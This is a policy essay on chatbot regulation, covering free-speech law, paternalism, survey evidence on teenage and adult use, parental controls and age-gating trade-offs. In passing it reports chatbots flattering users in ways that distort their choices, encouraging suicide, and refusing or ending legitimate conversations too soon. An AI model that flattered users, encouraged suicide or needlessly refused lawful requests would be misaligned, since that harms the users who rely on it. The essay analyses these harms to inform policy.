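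A promotion ban is easier to defend because it still allows most discussion. But it may favour one viewpoint, since a chatbot could criticise assisted dying but not defend it. The state would also need better evidence than a few transcripts, because the court in *Brown* rejected a law that rested on correlations. A ban would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if it covered only replies that urge or help a particular child to harm herself. A "reasonable measures" standard also helps, because it gives operators less reason to block harmless replies.

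The clause on obscene matter in Adam's Law is probably safe because obscenity isn't protected speech. The clause on simulated romance is riskier. The Assembly committee defended the June draft by arguing that it mostly covered "abhorrent content" for which a human adult would probably be liable. That argument works well for a ban on grooming, but it is weaker for the romance clause, which lawmakers added later, because an adult who expresses romantic interest in a teenager hasn't necessarily broken a law. New York's rule against offering minors personal opinions is even harder to defend because it could cover a chatbot's opinion of a poem.

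Requiring a crisis protocol makes the operator deliver a message, and the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. But courts are fairly lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information, and a crisis line's number should qualify. The annual reports required by SB 243 could be more vulnerable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social networks report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Counting crisis referrals involves much less opinion, so the suicide reports have a better chance of being upheld. A lockout like the one in New York's S 5668 goes well beyond a notice because it stops an adult's lawful conversation based on its subject.

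The ruling in *Free Speech Coalition* supports an age gate for sexual material harmful to minors, although a court would have to decide how it applies to a service that produces such material only when a user asks. The GUARD Act would be harder to defend because it would bar minors from all AI companions, whatever they discuss. It also doesn't let parents consent, which even Ohio's law allowed.

### Article 10 in Europe

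European judges would ask similar questions but apply a more flexible test. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom through a sufficiently clear law if the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the aims listed in the article, such as protecting health, morals or other people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether the restriction is proportionate and allows national authorities some discretion. It doesn't automatically apply a stricter test to content-based rules.

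That discretion can be wide where children are concerned. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the court accepted Britain's seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. But in *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), it found that Ireland could not impose an absolute ban on counselling groups telling women about abortion services abroad. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), it ruled against warning labels that described fairy tales with same-sex couples as harmful to children under 14.

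A promotion ban or an age gate would therefore probably be easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing suicide with anyone, or homosexuality with teenagers, could still fail.

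## Weighing protection against autonomy and access to information

Courts decide whether a legislature may pass a rule, but they don't settle whether it should. American and Chinese courts would treat a ban on chatbot erotica for adults very differently, but the harm the ban might prevent and the freedom it would take away are much the same in both countries.

### Adults and lawful choices

An adult can buy an explicit novel, read a memoir about a parent's assisted death or pick up a leaflet on taking drugs more safely. A chatbot that refuses to discuss these subjects removes one source of this material, often the most private one. Adults also know far more about their own health, beliefs and relationships than the chatbot's operator does. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others, but not merely for his own good.

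His argument is especially strong for harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous without requiring the person to stop. Refusing to answer wouldn't stop someone who intends to take a drug tonight, and she is safer if she knows not to do it alone. Someone who has already cut himself needs to know how to clean the wound and when to see a doctor.

The usual reply is that a person may not be choosing freely, and Mill made an exception for such cases. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what he called soft paternalism, which allows others to interfere with a choice that is substantially involuntary, or to delay a choice until they can find out whether it is involuntary. Hard paternalism would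 overrule even a calm and informed choice.

An acute suicidal crisis fits the exception well because it usually passes. In 1978, Richard Seiden reported on 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at one site in San Francisco, some of them decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

Dependence is harder to judge from outside. A woman who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a day may be neglecting her friends, or she may be housebound and have few friends. *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill parallel to Adam's Law, quotes an article by Fraser and colleagues that supports both views. They write that companions often complement human relationships, particularly during illness or loss, but warn that emotional reliance on them may crowd those relationships out. In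 a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT. The heaviest users reported more loneliness and dependence at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

There is better evidence that persuasive design can distort choices. In the sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues, a single exchange with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced they were right. They also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again.

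The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from what appears to be the same study. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that users prefer affirming answers and that banning them would remove much of what people come to chatbots for. But people would prefer flattery even if it misled them, so their preference doesn't show that it is harmless. ITIF is more persuasive when it objects that "sycophancy" is hard to define and might include ordinary politeness. To address this, the April draft of AB 2023 prohibited only flattery likely to have a substantial effect of "subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

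Under that wording, autonomy is a reason to regulate, which suggests a sensible distinction for adults. A companion chatbot interferes with a user's choices when it acts hurt because she missed a day, but not when it writes an explicit scene she asked for.

### A man in crisis and a woman with a settled interest

Suppose a man has been drinking alone since his partner left that afternoon. He tells a chatbot that he can't see a reason to go on and asks for a means of suicide. Respect for his autonomy is a poor reason to answer, because he may feel differently next week and could not undo what he did tonight. The chatbot should withhold the means, keep talking and try to connect him with a person. Soft paternalism justifies the operator in protecting him tonight, but not in closing his account for a month or refusing to discuss death with him next year.

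Suppose a 70-year-old woman with terminal cancer lives where assisted dying is legal. She has asked about it repeatedly over several months and has talked to her husband and her doctor. She wants to know who qualifies, how long the process takes and how other people have told their children. She should get full answers. Showing her a crisis notice each time she mentions death would treat a considered decision as a symptom, and she would probably stop asking.

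The chatbot should still not tell the woman how to end her life. The man could get the same instructions by describing himself as her, so withholding them from everyone may save his life. She would lose very little, because a legal process would give her a doctor to discuss this with. A ban on the whole subject would harm her much more without protecting him any better. Her state of mind could also change. If she wrote one night that she was a burden and wanted it over, the chatbot should respond to that message and not rely on her earlier calm.

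The same reasoning favours allowing erotica for adults who want it, since a taste for explicit stories is not evidence that anything is wrong with them.

### Minors' interests in protection and privacy

Teenagers need much the same information as adults but have fewer ways to get it. They may be unable to see a doctor or buy a book without their parents finding out, or to leave a home where someone is hurting them. ITIF points out that many young people use chatbots to discuss sexual identity, health and relationships because they feel unsafe or uncomfortable raising them in person.

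She also needs more protection than an adult. ITIF notes that children's ability to understand long-term consequences is generally not fully developed until about 15 or 16, and a bot that flatters or courts her can influence her more easily than it could most adults.

Protection and access to information conflict less than the political debate suggests. Protection is mostly about how a chatbot treats users, for example whether it flirts with them or urges them to stay up talking, while access to information is about what they can learn from it. A chatbot can explain contraception without flirting, and it can discuss depression without becoming a user's only confidant.

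The main conflict is over privacy. An operator can't notice that a girl is in danger without analysing what she writes. A parent who reads everything may discover that she is self-harming, which might save her life, but may also discover that she is gay, which could get her thrown out of her home. Age matters too. Most parents would expect to read a 10-year-old's messages, but a 17-year-old is months away from having an adult's privacy.

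### What users report gaining

Restrictions would affect many people. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. The figure a year earlier was 13.1%, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots*. A poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used chatbots for mental health in the past year.

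Most of these users are satisfied. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. In KFF's poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the survey of young people could not assess whether the advice was safe or clinically appropriate (AJMC, 2026). Favorable reports call for particular caution because people in Cheng and colleagues' study liked and trusted answers that made them behave worse.

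The public is more sceptical of chatbots than their users are. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were more negative, at 49% to 23%. These figures are opinions about other people and don't measure how chatbots affected them.

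The surveys are more useful for showing who would lose most from a restriction. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among people under 30 who had used AI for any health question, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Many users have other help, however. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot. A restriction would probably inconvenience these users, but it might leave uninsured young people with no other source of help.

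### Moving to other services

ITIF argues that bans may not work because children often get around them. Nobody appears to have measured how many teenagers moved to chatbots with fewer safeguards after Character.AI stopped them from using open-ended chat. The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after several American states required these checks, online searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by about half and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter. The data count searches rather than people and don't separate children from adults, but they suggest that many users went elsewhere.

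Some movement doesn't make a restriction pointless, since the users who stay away may be safer. Suppose that a share *d* of excluded users move to a service *k* times as dangerous as the one they left, and that the rest stop using chatbots. The group's total risk is then *d* × *k* times what it was before. If a quarter move to apps three times as dangerous, the result is

0.25 × 3 = 0.75,

so the risk falls by a quarter. If half move, the result is 1.5 and the restriction has made things worse. This leaves out any benefit that the users lose, and nobody knows *d* or *k* for companion chatbots. An operator could still reduce *d* by leaving teenagers a decent supervised version.

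### Monitoring and willingness to talk

McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% (about 5.2 million) of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Some may be hiding it, but others may not have thought it worth mentioning, so the figure doesn't show how many would stop asking if a parent could read the conversation.

In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high school students listen to a recording of a medical appointment. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality and others did not. The promise raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to return from 53% to 67%. Among students who heard the promise, 72% were willing to return if it was unconditional, compared with 62% if the doctor explained that there were exceptions.

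This evidence is also self-reported, because the students were describing what they would do with an imaginary doctor. Teenagers may also find a chatbot more or less private than a doctor's office. But the evidence suggests that even a justified exception to confidentiality, such as alerting parents in an emergency, puts off some of the teenagers it is meant to help. Letting parents read everything would probably put off more.

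### Who should decide

The federal CHATBOT Act would give most of the decisions to parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says the bill would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge" and reports that the committee approved it unanimously. The text introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account and would require a parent's verified consent for a teenager. A family account would let the parent limit time, turn off rewards and notifications, and read "a full record of the conversations and activity".

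Parents are a natural choice to set limits because they know the child and usually love her. They can also allow a mature 14-year-old more freedom than an anxious 16-year-old, which no statute can do. ITIF favours parental controls over uniform limits for this reason.

The bill's weak point is that family accounts give parents a log of everything their children write. These accounts are optional for teenagers, but without one, the operator must fix time limits and similar settings at their most protective level. A parent who trusts a 17-year-old and wants to give her more time would have to open an account and get access to her log as well. The parent could choose not to read it, but she would have no way to check. The bill as introduced also has no exception for parents who are themselves a danger to their child. ITIF, which otherwise likes the bill's emphasis on parents, warns that the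 logs carry serious risks for children of such parents and for older teenagers.

EFF adds that the records would attract hackers and litigants, and that a 17-year-old doesn't need permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia. That comparison is fair for a chatbot answering a homework question, but not for a companion chatbot that tells the teenager it misses her. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* goes too far in claiming that adults would have to identify themselves, because the bill as introduced expressly says that it doesn't require age verification. EFF argues more carefully that companies may check ages anyway, since the bill can hold them liable for knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances.

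Parental choice also depends on parents knowing what their children do. In the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but 51% of parents thought their own teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. The survey matched teenagers with their parents, so in at least 13% of the families, a teenager reported using chatbots and the parent did not. ITIF's preferred alternative, a "child flag" that works like an optional version of California's device signal, has the same limitation because it would leave out children whose parents never switch it on, including some who probably need protection most.

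Child-safety groups therefore want the state to set stricter limits that don't depend on each family. Children Now supported AB 2023 but objected that the bill's definition of harm included psychological harm only if it was severe. It also wanted the bill to address chatbots that seem "friendly or romantic". The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the bill did too little to protect children. Uniform limits protect a child with inattentive parents, but a ban on friendliness could make a chatbot worse at comforting that child.

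Operators see problems before legislatures do and can respond faster. ITIF would like operators to develop shared standards themselves. But they earn money from attention, so they have reason to make companions too engaging, and they pay for lawsuits, so they have reason to end conversations about suicide too soon. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) argues for strong privacy law and large penalties to change that business model.

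These proposals all leave little to young people, who know best whether it is safe for their parents to find out what they ask. A reasonable division would give each party the decisions it is equipped to make. The state should forbid every operator to encourage suicide, supply the means for it or pursue a romance with a child, since no parent needs the option of allowing these things. The committee-approved version of the CHATBOT Act moves in this direction by requiring reasonable efforts against obscene content and against "materially assisting suicide". Parents should control time, spending and optional features. Teenagers should be able to ask about sex, abuse and mental health without a parent reading the transcript, except in a narrow set of emergencies, which the operator explains beforehand. The age at which that privacy starts is a matter of judgement, but 13 is easier to defend than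 18.

### Three policies and who bears their errors

A legislature could impose the same limits on everyone, limit only users whom the operator identifies as minors, or restrict everyone by default and let adults opt in to the restricted material by proving their age (adult opt-in).

The illustrative table below applies each policy to erotica, using the 900 million adults and 100 million minors from the earlier age example and assuming that a fifth of each group wants erotica. The minors-only policy has the same error rates as in that example, 12% for minors and 5% for adults. For adult opt-in, the table assumes that a third of interested adults can't or won't prove their age and that 2% of interested minors get past the check.

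| Policy | Interested adults refused | Interested minors admitted | Who bears most of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits for all | 180 million | None, if the filter works | Every adult who wants the material |
| Limits for minors only | 9 million | 2.4 million | Minors who seem older, and adults who seem younger |
| Adult opt-in | 60 million | 0.4 million | Adults without ID, or with good reason not to show it |

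Compared with limits for minors only, adult opt-in keeps out two million more minors but also 51 million more adults, about 25 for each minor. That may be acceptable for erotica, because adults can easily find it elsewhere and can decide later to take the check. Opt-in also creates a sensitive list of people who asked for sexual material, so the operator should keep as little of it as possible.

The same trade-off would be a bad one for conversations about suicide, abuse or sexual health, because a refusal harms adults more and many of the excluded minors would be looking for information that protects them. Chatbots should give everyone careful answers on these subjects without an age check.

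Limits that protect only minors also do nothing for adults in crisis. The 23-year-old in Texas and the 26-year-old in Florida, whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI, would have passed any accurate age check. The rules against encouraging suicide and supplying means should therefore apply to all users, including adults who have verified their age to read erotica, since that choice does not imply consent to having a chatbot character approve a suicide plan.
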